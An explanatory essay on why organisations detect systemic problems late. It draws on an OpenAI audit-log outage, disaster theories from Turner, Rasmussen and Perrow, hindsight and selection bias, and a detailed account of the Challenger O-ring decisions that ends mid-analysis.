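# Organisational blind spots: why institutions are slow to detect systemic problems that no one inside can explain

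## What an organisational blind spot is

An organisational blind spot is something that an organisation as a whole fails to see, even though signs of it reach some of its members or appear in its records. Sociologists, psychologists and accident investigators have studied blind spots for about half a century, mostly by working backwards from disasters. Many blind spots involve a systemic problem, which is a fault that comes from how parts, rules or teams work together, rather than from one person's error, and shows up in many places. Such a fault can grow for months or years before anyone in charge recognises it. The British sociologist Barry Turner called this time the incubation period of a disaster, during which events that conflict with accepted beliefs build up unnoticed or misread.

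In a small example from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, nobody died and the cause turned out to be simple. OpenAI sells other firms access to its models through its API Platform, where it keeps audit logs that record each time somebody creates an access key, invites a user or changes a project's settings. OpenAI's help page *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform* describes these logs as an "immutable record" that security teams can use to find security issues and compliance risks.

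According to OpenAI's (2026) incident report, the company split one large service into several smaller ones in November 2025. One of the new services lacked a correct value for an environment variable, a setting supplied to a program from outside its code. Without it the service could not publish audit-log events, so events from every part of the platform that had moved to that service never reached the immutable record and were lost. OpenAI had alerting, but a second, unrelated fault in the same publishing path had disrupted the monitoring, and the company had no alarm for a fall in the number of events.

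On 19 February 2026, at 16:47 Pacific time, OpenAI opened an incident after customers reported the gap. Engineers found log entries showing failed writes to Kafka, the software that carried the events. They traced the failures to the missing setting and deployed a fix at 19:04. OpenAI could not fully restore the lost data because Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, had no detailed history of database changes and OpenAI's own pipelines had not stored a full one. The company could rebuild many of the entries, which covered 18 types of event, from other sources, but it could not recover the details of who had acted, including the key or user session and the network address. A customer investigating a suspicious access key from the affected months might therefore be unable to find out who had created it.

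### From a sign to an action

Four things have to happen before an organisation repairs a fault like this: a sign of it exists, someone notices the sign, someone connects it to other signs and explains it, and someone with authority acts. Kiesler and Sproull (1982) similarly divided how managers sense problems into noticing, interpreting and incorporating.

Once the incident was opened, OpenAI took two hours and seventeen minutes to explain the problem and fix it. Almost all the rest of the delay came from failing to notice the problem. Detection lag is the time from the first occurrence of a problem to its recognition by people with the authority to act. Here it ran from some day in November to 19 February, or between 81 and 110 days. This uncertainty is typical because people usually have to reconstruct afterwards when a hidden fault began. Two careful accounts of the same failure can report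 quite different lags because they measure from different events.

The remedy depends on which step failed. If a fault leaves no sign, somebody has to build something that produces one, as OpenAI did when it changed its code so that publishing errors surface and appear in its metrics. If signs exist and nobody looks, the usual remedy is an alarm sent to a particular person. A US National Institute of Standards and Technology security control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, requires systems to alert named staff or roles within a set time when audit logging fails. That control would probably not have been enough at OpenAI, because the monitoring was also faulty, and both faults were in the same publishing path. OpenAI has since added separate monitoring, in the system that collects the logs, for unexpected drops in each type of event.

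Missing log entries are hard to notice unless someone expects to see them. That same November, when developers' request logs stopped updating, they complained within about two days on OpenAI's community forum, in a thread headed *Unable to see any log entries in OpenAI Dashboard*. Request logs are different from audit logs, and there is no known link between that outage and the audit-log fault. But developers may have noticed the outage quickly because they look at request logs while they work, whereas an administrator may open an audit log only when something has already gone wrong.

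When an organisation's members notice many signs of a problem but cannot explain them, they need contact with people who have the missing information, and more alarms do little to help. The obstacle is often a silo, a unit whose information does not routinely reach other units that need it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term structural secrecy for the way division of labour and hierarchy hide information without anyone intending it. If someone has explained the problem correctly and nothing happens, the organisation lacks a person with both the duty and the power to act, and better information will not fix that.

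That last gap relates to what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials each contribute a little to an outcome, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. In his later essay *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson adds that the same difficulty arises when investigators examine the organisation's design instead of the outcome. Many people shaped the design over many years, and some have left. The people who knew of a defect may not have been the ones with the power to fix it.

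The problem of many hands concerns responsibility, while a blind spot concerns perception, so an organisation can have either without the other. But the two reinforce each other. If no one is responsible for how the parts fit together, no one has the job of watching how they fit. Thompson proposes appointing overseers who are responsible for the structure itself, though he concedes that this adds more hands. He also concedes that overseers need inside knowledge, which they tend to get through friendships with the people they oversee, and that these friendships make them less independent.

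He also insists on separating structural defects from individual errors, and the OpenAI case illustrates why. A wrong setting in one service is an ordinary error that might have lasted an hour on its own. It lasted for months because a monitor was also broken and an alarm was missing, and that combination made the problem systemic.

### Who knew what

After a failure, the public usually asks who knew about the problem. The answer may be that nobody did, that several people each knew a part, or that some knew and kept quiet. Accounts of disasters often fail to distinguish these cases, although they need different remedies.

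As far as OpenAI's report shows, nobody inside the company knew about the lost audit events until customers complained. The case still counts as a blind spot because the company's systems had recorded the failed writes, whereas a fault that left no trace with anyone would simply be unknown.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 are the standard example of information scattered across agencies. The 9/11 Commission concluded that American agencies had not shared information or pooled their analysis. Thompson finds that wording evasive because it does not say who failed to share, so a reformer cannot tell which office to redesign. His criticism is reasonable, but the commission's co-chair had a practical reason for not listing culprits, which was that doing so would have destroyed the commission.

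Credit-rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007 are a different kind of case. Thompson writes that some of their analysts knew they were giving high ratings to nearly worthless securities. Rating such securities brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse, and the investment banks pressed hard for high ratings. A shared database would have changed little, because some analysts already knew about the problem. People who stay silent because they would suffer for speaking up need protection, or a change in what the organisation pays them to do.

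The 2001 attacks also show that the threefold division is incomplete. Field officers of the FBI sent repeated warnings, and senior officials in Washington ignored them. The officials may have misjudged the warnings or had no time for them, but they had been told. In a review of how executives perceive their surroundings, Starbuck and Milliken (1988) cite research on why this is common: people in hierarchies pay more attention to messages from above than to messages from below, even though more messages start below.

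Wei Choo (2008), in *Organizational disasters*, makes a similar distinction between what he calls epistemic blind spots, risk denial and structural impediment, using cases including Enron and the space shuttle Columbia. Real failures rarely fit one category. For example, an engineer may know one fact, misjudge its importance and then hesitate to mention it.

Thompson argues that ignorance excuses an executive only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent, and that it was negligent if mistakes of the kind that occurred were likely, even if the executive could not have foreseen the particular one.

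### Noticed and still unexplained

In August 1999 crows began dying in noticeable numbers around New York, and several residents of Queens fell ill with encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. By September horses on Long Island were sick too. According to *Expect the Unexpected* (2000), a US Senate report, doctors quickly linked the human cases to St. Louis encephalitis, a common mosquito-borne disease. The Centers for Disease Control, the federal public health agency, confirmed that diagnosis from changes in patients' blood and spinal fluid.

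The diagnosis was wrong. The cause was West Nile virus, which had never before appeared in the western hemisphere. *A Cautionary Tale*, published in the medical newsletter Infectious Disease Alert, corrected the newsletter's earlier summary of the outbreak and pointed to the clue that people had at first failed to recognise. Birds, including exotic birds at the Bronx Zoo, had been dying before and during the human outbreak, and their carcasses showed inflammation of the brain and heart.

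People who dealt with patients, with birds and with horses each saw sick or dead ones, but they worked in silos and lacked a reason to put the three together and an easy way to do it. In GAO's *West Nile Virus* (2000), a review by the investigative office of the US Congress, many officials said the events had exposed a need for better communication between animal health and public health agencies. Some also found the existing way of sharing information slow and inefficient.

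The mistaken diagnosis of St. Louis encephalitis probably did as much damage as the silos did. It seemed to explain the human cases, and doctors who can explain their patients' illness have little reason to look for dead crows. *Common errors of reasoning* (1999), an analysis of inquiries into child-protection work in Britain, found a similar pattern among social workers and their colleagues, who overlooked important data that other professionals held and were slow to revise a judgement even as evidence against it mounted.

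Blind spots can also arise because people treat not having heard of a problem as evidence that it doesn't exist. The sociologist Ron Westrum, in *Savants and Social Intelligence* (1978), examined how scientists had treated reports of anomalies such as meteors striking the ground. A common argument was that if such things were real, the scientist would have heard of them. That argument assumes that reports travel well, but Westrum found that scientists think reporting is more complete than it often is. People in a company might similarly reason that if a fault were serious, another team would have raised it. If every team thinks this, a hundred people can each see something odd without the organisation registering a problem.

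Starbuck and Milliken separate noticing from sensemaking, their word for working out what a stimulus means, and argue that noticing may matter at least as much to solving problems. The lost audit logs fit their view, but the New York outbreak fits it poorly. They also warn against wishing for perfect perception, since all useful perception filters. Someone who registered every stimulus equally could not follow a conversation in a noisy street, and an organisation that chased every oddity would get nothing done. An overlooked sign therefore does not prove much by itself.

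### Hindsight and selection

Most evidence about blind spots comes from people who already know the outcome. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event more foreseeable once its outcome is known. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured it in a 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a medical journal reprinted in 2003. His subjects read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for most of them.

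In all 24 comparisons across six versions of the experiment, subjects who believed the reported outcome had happened judged it more probable, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Among English-speaking students, the estimated probability of a British victory rose from 33.8 to 57.2 per cent. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. Hebrew-speaking subjects rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant it was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Those who believed the British had won gave it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." An inquiry that searches old memos for warnings is open to the same distortion.

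Some of that adjustment may be legitimate, since people do learn from outcomes, and Fischhoff admits that nobody can state the correct probability of a unique event. Attempts to replicate his work have also had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a replication atlas, lists a success from 2021, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures from 2024 and 2025. The bias is a good reason to distrust the claim that "they should have known", but there is no fixed correction for readers to apply.

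Governments also set up inquiries into organisations that failed, and this selection on the outcome would be a problem even if investigators had perfect memories and no bias. Suppose a hundred organisations ignore the same kind of warning and two of them suffer a disaster. Investigators will find an ignored warning in both cases, even though the other 98 organisations ignored it and came to no harm. To learn whether ignoring the warning was dangerous, investigators would also need to know how often disaster struck organisations that heeded it, and they seldom look at those.

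Starbuck and Milliken make the point with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The presidential commission identified bent rules and neglected channels of communication, but many of the same things had happened before earlier flights that landed safely, and no participant had called them mistakes then. They also endorse the stronger claim that crises and successes come from substantially the same processes, which may go too far. A habit that does no harm on twenty flights can still cause disaster on the next, and only a comparison between organisations with and without the habit could settle how much it matters.

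Documents written before the outcome was known reduce hindsight bias but not selection bias. Correcting for selection requires cases where the same signs appeared and no disaster followed, which are scarce because people rarely investigate when nothing goes wrong. The audit-log outage is also a selected case, since OpenAI investigated and published an account after customers noticed missing data and complained. A gap that no customer noticed would not have led to an incident report.

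## Theories of how a problem grows unseen

Barry Turner built the best-known theory of organisational blind spots from organisations that had failed, so his work had a selection problem. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) compared the public inquiries into three British disasters. At Aberfan in Wales in 1966, a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school and nearby houses, killing 144 people. At Hixon in Staffordshire in 1968, an express train hit a lorry carrying a 120-ton electrical transformer over a newly installed automatic crossing, killing 11. In 1973, a fire at Summerland, a leisure centre on the Isle of Man, killed 50. According to Wei Choo, Turner eventually analysed 84 accident reports the British government had published over eleven years. He set out the full theory in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978).

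### Turner's six stages

The sequence starts with shared beliefs about what is dangerous, and with matching precautions in laws, codes of practice and custom. During the incubation period that follows, events that contradict those beliefs go unnoticed. Then a precipitating event occurs that people cannot ignore, and it changes how they see everything before it. The next stage, the onset, is the immediate harm. During rescue and salvage, people improvise with a rough new idea of what went wrong. Finally, an inquiry reports its findings, and people revise their beliefs and precautions to match. *Conceptualisation in Preparation for Risk Discourse* (Lauder, 2011), a thesis that tries to put the theory to practical use, concentrates on the initial beliefs and the incubation period because the failure of foresight originates there.

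At Aberfan, the National Coal Board, which ran the mines, did not recognise sliding waste heaps as a serious threat, even though one had slid after heavy rain in December 1939 at Cilfynydd, about five miles away. The official tribunal later described earlier slides of this kind over almost 100 pages, according to AGU (2016), a blog post from the American Geophysical Union. Those slides belong to the incubation period. The precipitating event was the movement of the heap above Aberfan, and the onset was the moment roughly 100,000 tons of slurry hit the school. The prime minister ordered an inquiry, which reported in August 1967.

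Turner found several features common to the three disasters. People held rigid beliefs about where danger lay, and organisations disregarded complaints from outsiders. A conspicuous problem sometimes drew attention away from a bigger one. Organisations failed to comply with regulations, and people played down emerging dangers. Strangers, such as visitors and trespassers, made the hazard worse. At Summerland, for example, three boys smoking in a vacant part of the building started the fire.

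The organisations also had trouble handling information, which is the feature that matters most for blind spots. Turner called information "variably disjunctive" when the parties dealing with a problem cannot all get the same information and so interpret the problem differently. Summerland seems to be an example. One architect designed the outside of the building and another the inside, and because they did not coordinate their work, the combination carried fire risks that might not have shown in either design alone.

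Turner's account of incubation excludes disasters that people saw coming but lacked the resources to prevent, and those about which nobody had any information. He also thought that one person's mistake rarely causes a disaster in a place that people believed to be safe. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, quotes him as writing that an individual needs time and the unwitting help of a large organisation's resources to cause one. The three disasters he studied had each been incubating for years.

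It is harder to say how many years a problem incubates. Lauder reports that Turner gave examples of incubation periods longer than 100 years, while later researchers found ranges of 1 to 19 and 3 to 30 years. A century-long incubation period is suspect because an investigator who can go back that far has great freedom to choose where to begin.

### Drift towards a boundary

Turner mostly explains why people miss the discrepant events. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered a reason why such events keep happening. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictured everyday work as movement inside a space whose three edges are bankruptcy, an unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Workers constantly try small variations in how they do a job, which he compared to the random motion of gas molecules. But people tend to keep the variations that save effort, and managers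 favour the ones that save money. Both pressures push practice away from overwork and bankruptcy, and so towards unsafe performance.

Workers may not see that edge coming because hazardous operations usually have several layers of defence. If someone breaches one layer, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. How far one worker can safely go therefore depends on what people in other departments have already done to the other layers, which the worker usually can't know. The disrupted monitoring at OpenAI may have been such a breach, since a broken monitor does no visible harm while there is nothing for it to catch.

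Rasmussen's main example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, lorries routinely carried excess loads, and the ship took too many passengers. Managers had also moved the ship to a port with a different berth, which changed the docking procedure, and had put the crew under time pressure. In Rasmussen's account, people in different departments were each trying to run their own part cheaply, and none of them could see the whole pattern. Their combined decisions left the ship in a condition where a single ordinary slip could sink it. He thought that if someone had prevented the slip that did, another would very likely have triggered the accident later.

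If Rasmussen is right, safety measures should often disappoint. People given a wider safety margin will probably use it up, and a safety campaign can counter the pressure to cut costs only while the campaign continues. He thought the most promising approach was to identify the boundaries of safe operation, make them visible to workers and let workers practise near them. An organisation could check all these claims without waiting for a disaster.

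Rasmussen's own evidence for drift was limited because it came from court reports on accidents such as Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, where any drift had already ended badly. A later computer simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduced the drift he described. This shows that his assumptions are enough to produce drift, but because the modellers built those assumptions in, it cannot show that real organisations behave this way.

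The safety researcher Sidney Dekker developed the idea of drift in *Drift into Failure* (2011). Ansell's *Disaster Incubation* explains that Dekker saw organisations as open systems that adapt to several changing demands at once. Each adaptation can seem reasonable to the people who make it, but together the adaptations can move the organisation away from the standards that kept it safe. Ansell pairs this with Scott Snook's study of how American forces shot down their own helicopters over northern Iraq. Different groups had each settled into practices that worked well for them but conflicted with the wider rules. Diane Vaughan's closely related concept, the normalisation of deviance, describes how people gradually accept a warning sign because earlier occurrences did no visible harm.

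Dekker's criticism that Turner thought too mechanically, looking for the broken component that set off an accident, seems unfair. Turner had written that the nature of the last error is relatively unimportant, because so many predisposing factors have usually accumulated before a disaster. The two differ more in what they ask investigators to look for. Turner asks them to look for events that people should have found strange. In Dekker's account, no single step may look strange, so investigators have to compare current practice with that of several years ago.

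### Failures that nobody could have understood

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some accidents would happen however good the precautions were. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he called a system interactively complex if separate small failures can combine in ways nobody expected, and tightly coupled if one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. A nuclear power plant is both. Wei Choo contrasts it with a large university, where unexpected interactions happen all the time but a strike rarely causes a breakdown, because staff can reschedule classes.

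Perrow thought that most accidents in risky systems came from a single major failure that someone could have prevented, but that a substantial minority came from two or more small failures that interacted unexpectedly. He called the latter system accidents and said that the interactions were generally incomprehensible.

Perrow and Turner disagree about what the organisation is missing. Turner holds that the knowledge exists in pieces that someone could in principle have put together, while for Perrow the decisive fact may be an interaction that nobody knows about until it happens. Better communication between departments would therefore help a great deal in Turner's cases but perhaps very little in Perrow's.

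Turner and Nick Pidgeon replied to Perrow in the second edition of *Man-Made Disasters* (1997) that complexity and coupling had turned out to be difficult to use in analysis and were probably not independent of each other, and that his theory was too deterministic. For prediction, the first complaint seems to me the most serious, because if analysts cannot agree before an accident on whether a plant is tightly coupled, they can always decide afterwards that it was.

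Another reply came from research on high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with relatively few accidents. Two leading researchers, Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, studied examples such as nuclear aircraft carriers and hospital emergency departments. According to Wei Choo, these organisations worry about failure and examine near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. They distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to front-line work and prepare to recover from errors. They also let the person with the most expertise decide, regardless of rank. They respond strongly even to weak signs of trouble, to which most organisations respond weakly.

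The research makes it plausible that good habits can prevent accidents in complex systems, but it does not refute Perrow, who thought system accidents were unavoidable but rare. If each ship had a one in a thousand chance of such an accident each year, researchers who watched ten ships for twenty years would see no accident about 82 per cent of the time, even if the crews' habits made no difference. Researchers also chose these organisations for their good records, which again selects on the outcome, this time success.

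Perrow later narrowed the dispute by writing that only a few disasters would be system accidents and that the "vast majority" would have organisational and ultimately sociocultural causes. On that view, the theories of Turner and the high-reliability researchers apply to most disasters.

### Telling the theories apart

The theories overlap so much that one accident report can usually support several of them. Telling them apart would require evidence that investigators seldom collect.

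Turner's theory would gain support if documents from before the trigger showed that different people each knew part of the problem and that the parts together were enough to identify it. To test Perrow's theory, investigators could give all the records available at the time to a fresh team of experts who did not know the outcome. If the experts still could not explain what was happening in the time the operators had, sharing information would not have helped. If they worked it out quickly, that would favour Turner's explanation.

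To test the drift theory, researchers would have to record how people actually do a job, year after year, both in places that have accidents and in places that never do. Rasmussen's version would be supported if practice moved towards the limit faster where pressure on cost or workload was rising. Dekker's version also requires that outsiders who judged each change without knowing what followed would mostly find it reasonable. Researchers could test the high reliability theory by comparing organisations that have the five habits with others that run the same kind of technology without them, ideally choosing the organisations before anyone knew their accident records.

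### Experts who expect to be told

The scientists in Westrum's study of anomalies assumed that they would have heard of an anomaly if it were real. Westrum called this mistake the fallacy of centrality, and well-placed, competent people in any organisation can make it. Science Frontiers' *Blinded By The Night* (1985) recounts that Westrum used several cases to show how experts reject unwelcome evidence, including the existence of thousands of children whose parents had battered them. A doctor who expects to hear of every such child will be reassured by the absence of reports, even though parents have every reason to hide the injuries.

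A lack of reports is evidence that nothing is wrong, but its strength depends on how reliably people report faults. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a serious fault exists, and that nobody reports faults that aren't there. If she would hear about a real fault nine times in ten, hearing nothing should reduce her estimate to about 1 per cent. If she would hear about it only two times in ten, hearing nothing should reduce her estimate only to about 8 per cent. The fallacy is to use the first calculation when the second applies. Senior people may be especially prone to it, because they receive so many reports that they can easily believe they receive all of them.

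Something similar seems to have happened after Aberfan. According to the British Academy's *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath*, the Coal Board's chairman, Lord Robens, announced that an unknown spring beneath the heap had caused the disaster. Villagers, whose knowledge he had not counted, objected that they had known about the spring all their lives.

Unlike Turner's rigid beliefs, the fallacy can be tested for directly. A manager can plant a harmless fault, or pick a known one, and see whether word of it reaches them. Lauder cites a remark attributed to Winston Churchill after the fall of Singapore in 1942, in which he wondered why his advisers had not known, why nobody had told him, and why he had not asked.

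### Three ways to lose a warning

Wei Choo sorts failures by what happens to a warning. In an epistemic blind spot, people do not heed a warning because it does not fit their beliefs or they lack a frame for recognising it. Before the September 2001 attacks, American officials had reports about Bin Laden's followers and flight training, but they generally expected an attack overseas. In August 2001 the president received a briefing titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US".

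In risk denial, people register the warning and then discount it. In mid-1994, internal auditors at Barings, a British merchant bank, objected in a report that Nick Leeson was running both the trading and the back office in Singapore. Several of the bank's most senior executives saw the report. By February 1995 nobody had separated the two jobs, and Leeson's unauthorised trading had lost about $1 billion, which bankrupted the bank.

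A structural impediment occurs when people recognise a warning but rules, ranks and divisions of labour hinder their response. In 2003 a five-year-old boy at Children's Hospital Boston had a seizure after surgery. An epilepsy specialist, reached by phone, ordered less medication than the standard protocol because he did not want to interfere with the next phase of treatment. A neurological resident found the doses alarmingly low but did not intervene. An intensive-care doctor was also surprised, but understood that others were managing the seizure and left the decision to the specialist. By the time a more senior doctor arrived, the boy had stopped breathing.

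Hierarchies also lose information as it moves up. Lauder cites an estimate that 98 per cent of a message's content may disappear in an organisation with six levels. A loss of only about half at each level would produce that figure, and a busy manager who summarises a long memo in a paragraph can easily cut that much in good faith.

The three categories help in choosing a remedy, but they predict little because they classify a warning by what happened to it, which nobody knows until afterwards. They can also be hard to apply. Wei Choo classifies Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, as a case of epistemic blind spots. Yet the Senate investigation he cites found that Enron's board had received substantial information and explicitly authorised many of the improper transactions. Risk denial would describe the case at least as well, and so might complicity.

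### Can the theories predict anything?

The most serious objection to all these theories is that almost any large organisation would appear to have been incubating a disaster if one happened tomorrow. Large organisations always have some complaints, lapsed rules and misunderstandings between departments, whether or not a disaster follows. Perrow acknowledged in 1994 that accident investigations have this selection problem.

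Lauder provides the best evidence for the objection, though he is sympathetic to Turner. He collected more than 250 phenomena that researchers had blamed for failures and reduced them to 24 statements about failing to see, to appreciate or to act. He found that some of the phenomena could be used only in hindsight, because nobody could say clearly when they began to apply. He also quotes Pidgeon and O'Leary's view that identifying a system's vulnerability in advance is an "epistemologically impossible task".

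Turner's best defence is the two exclusions in his definition, one of which covers disasters that were truly unpredictable. If such disasters exist, the claim that a disaster incubated can be false in a given case. Lauder would drop both exclusions. He would drop that one because inquiries always seem able to show that warning signs were available. But inquiries would find such signs in hindsight even if the signs had been worthless at the time, so dropping the exclusion makes the theory harder to test.

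Hindsight does not force investigators to find fault, which also helps Turner's case. *Avoidable and unavoidable mistakes in child protection work*, an analysis of 45 British inquiries, found that 42 per cent of them did not criticise the social workers. Investigators can evidently accept that people did their best with limited knowledge, although investigators who blame nobody may still list many missed signs.

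A better reply is to turn a finding made in hindsight into a regularity that others can check. Investigators of aircraft accidents used to show that a pilot had the necessary data and conclude that the pilot was at fault. *Perspectives on Human Error* recounts that the psychologist Paul Fitts and a colleague asked instead what might have affected the pilots' performance. They found that, with the existing displays and controls, people misread instruments or operated the wrong control relatively often, especially when the task was demanding. That result also applies to pilots who have not crashed, and designers can use it to identify risky cockpits. No comparable result exists for Turner's incubation period as a whole, though Rasmussen's claim that people use up extra safety margins could become one.

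Some researchers have tried to use the theory for foresight. Lauder turned the usable phenomena into questions for executives to ask before anything goes wrong. He recommends what he calls constructive pessimism, keeping a concern open until strong evidence shows that it is harmless. He tried the questions on practitioners and judged them to have practical value, but called the results preliminary. In a later book, Lauder reworks Turner's model as an aid to foresight, but its full worked example is a past case, so the analyst already knows the outcome. Macrae, in *Early warnings, weak signals and learning from healthcare disasters*, sees acting on early warning signs before harm occurs as one of the most urgent challenges in patient safety. Macrae has also examined how airline risk managers look for unknown threats, and observes that many of the most serious ones lie at or just beyond the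 limits of current knowledge.

One drawback of constructive pessimism is that it does not show which worries to investigate first. Lauder himself notes that when NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, the fault was one of 4,222 issues that the agency classified as critical. Keeping all of them open until someone proved them harmless would not have helped engineers choose among them. To test the questions fairly, researchers would ask executives in many organisations to write down their answers and rank their worries before anyone knew which organisations would fail. They would then check whether the highest-ranked worries came true more often than the rest.

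## Engineering inquiries: the Space Shuttle and the General Motors ignition switch

No such test seems to exist. The closest substitutes are two inquiries into engineering failures, because the organisations had written so much down before anyone knew the outcome. One concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The other concerns an ignition switch in small cars that General Motors (GM) took more than a decade to recall. Engineers at NASA and its contractor saw the fault in the shuttle, measured it and argued about it for years. GM's engineers knew that the switch turned too easily, and later learned that airbags were failing in the same cars, but for years they could not explain why.

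### How burnt seals became acceptable

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the pad. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. Each booster's steel case came in segments. At each joint between segments, called a field joint, two thin rubber seals called O-rings had to hold in the burning gas. Putty shielded the rings from the heat, and the second ring was a backup for the first. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident found that neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

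The first sign of trouble came in a ground test in 1977, when Thiokol filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Its designers had calculated that pressure would tighten the joint, but the joint opened, which would loosen the grip on the rings just after ignition. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this would matter much. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" and drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign, one warning of "catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to either, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

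In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, gas eroded the primary O-ring in a booster field joint to a depth of 0.053 inches. This was the deepest erosion found on any field joint's primary O-ring in the boosters NASA recovered. Yet nobody raised it at the top-level readiness review before the third flight or entered it in Marshall's problem-tracking system.

By late 1982 further tests had persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray was right about the backup ring, which might not seal once the joint had opened. They moved the joint from "Criticality 1R", where R stood for redundant, to "Criticality 1", meaning one failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew. NASA's rules required a backup for parts like this, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers told the commission they had still believed the backup would work unless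 a joint's parts fitted unusually badly. Staff at Marshall and Thiokol were still writing 1R on their tracking documents long after the change.

The next important decision followed flight 41-B in February 1984, when gas damaged one field joint and one nozzle joint, at the base of a booster. This time Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still held in a laboratory test. In its tracking entry, Marshall concluded that the damage was "not a constraint to future launches", and the top-level review agreed to fly with some erosion. The rings were never supposed to burn, but NASA now allowed them to burn to a limited depth, with a margin of about 5 per cent.

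Flight 51-C, in January 1985, was the coldest launch so far, with the joints at 53°F. Soot got past the first O-ring in two field joints, and for the first time heat reached a second O-ring. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made this more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way, but it called the condition "acceptable", though "not desirable". Thiokol's analysis filled 18 pages, but by the top-level review it had shrunk to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

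Thiokol found worse damage on 25 June 1985, when it took apart a nozzle joint from flight 51-B. The first ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The second ring had held but had also eroded. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, said the calculated maximum applied only to a ring that sealed. He argued that this one had probably been faulty from the start, with the putty hiding the fault during a weak leak test, and that a stronger test would catch the next faulty ring. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, thought this missed the point, since an analysis that had failed for the nozzle joint was suspect for the field joints too.

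Mulloy then imposed a launch constraint, which in principle barred further flights until someone resolved the problem. He waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem, although a Thiokol team was still trying to solve it. Brian Russell, the engineer who had drafted the reasons for closing it, told the commission he had done so "because I was asked to do it."

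On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, staff at Marshall marked the problem as closed. Mulloy called this an error and said it was why nobody mentioned the constraint at Challenger's readiness review. But the main review took place on 15 January, eight days before the closure, so only an earlier entry could have had that effect, the one from 18 December recording Thiokol's request.

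### Two causes at once

The engineers also had a good explanation for the damage that was unrelated to cold. To check a joint, technicians pumped air into the space between the two rings and watched for a leak. At low pressure the putty could hold the air in and hide a bad ring, so NASA raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The stronger test blew holes in the putty, and hot gas could later shoot through them in narrow jets. Damage to nozzle joints rose from 12 per cent of flights to 56 per cent and then to 88 per cent. Mulloy agreed in testimony that the test could cause the problem he was worried about.

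The field joints followed a similar pattern. The commission's table lists field-joint damage on one of the first nine flights and on six of the 15 after the leak-test pressure was raised to 200 pounds. The commission wrote that the later rate was over half, but its table does not support this. The leak test explained a lot of the evidence, which made it easier to stop looking for other causes, as the diagnosis of St. Louis encephalitis had in New York.

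Thiokol did investigate how cold affected the O-rings. In bench tests that it reported in June 1985, engineers squeezed a piece of O-ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart about as fast as a joint opened. At 100°F the rubber kept up with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. In a real joint, the crucial period lasted well under a second.

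On 27 January 1986 forecasters predicted overnight temperatures near 20°F at the launch site. Robert Ebeling, who managed the booster's ignition system at Thiokol, called a meeting of engineers, and by evening they were on a conference call with Marshall. Thiokol first advised in writing against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which its boosters had flown. The engineers had evidence from the sooty joints of flight 51-C and from bench tests, but no data from colder flights. Thiokol had also fired motors on the ground at 40, 45 and 49°F without damage, although those motors were lying on their sides. On flight 61-A, gas had passed the rings in two field joints even at 75°F. Thiokol and Marshall still disagreed about how far the joint opened, and had not finished the test meant to settle the question.

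The managers compared the temperatures of the flights that had suffered damage. Those ranged from 53 to 75°F with no obvious pattern. They did not look at the flights without damage, and the commission showed that this made all the difference. All four flights at 63°F or below had field-joint damage, compared with only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. (One of the 20 should not count, because its boosters sank and nobody could inspect them.)

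Even this small number of flights gave some evidence of a link between cold and damage. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 23 inspected flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 250. The increase in leak-test pressure does not account for the pattern. Among the 15 flights after the increase, all four cold flights had damage, compared with two of the 11 warm ones, a difference that would occur by chance about 1 time in 90.

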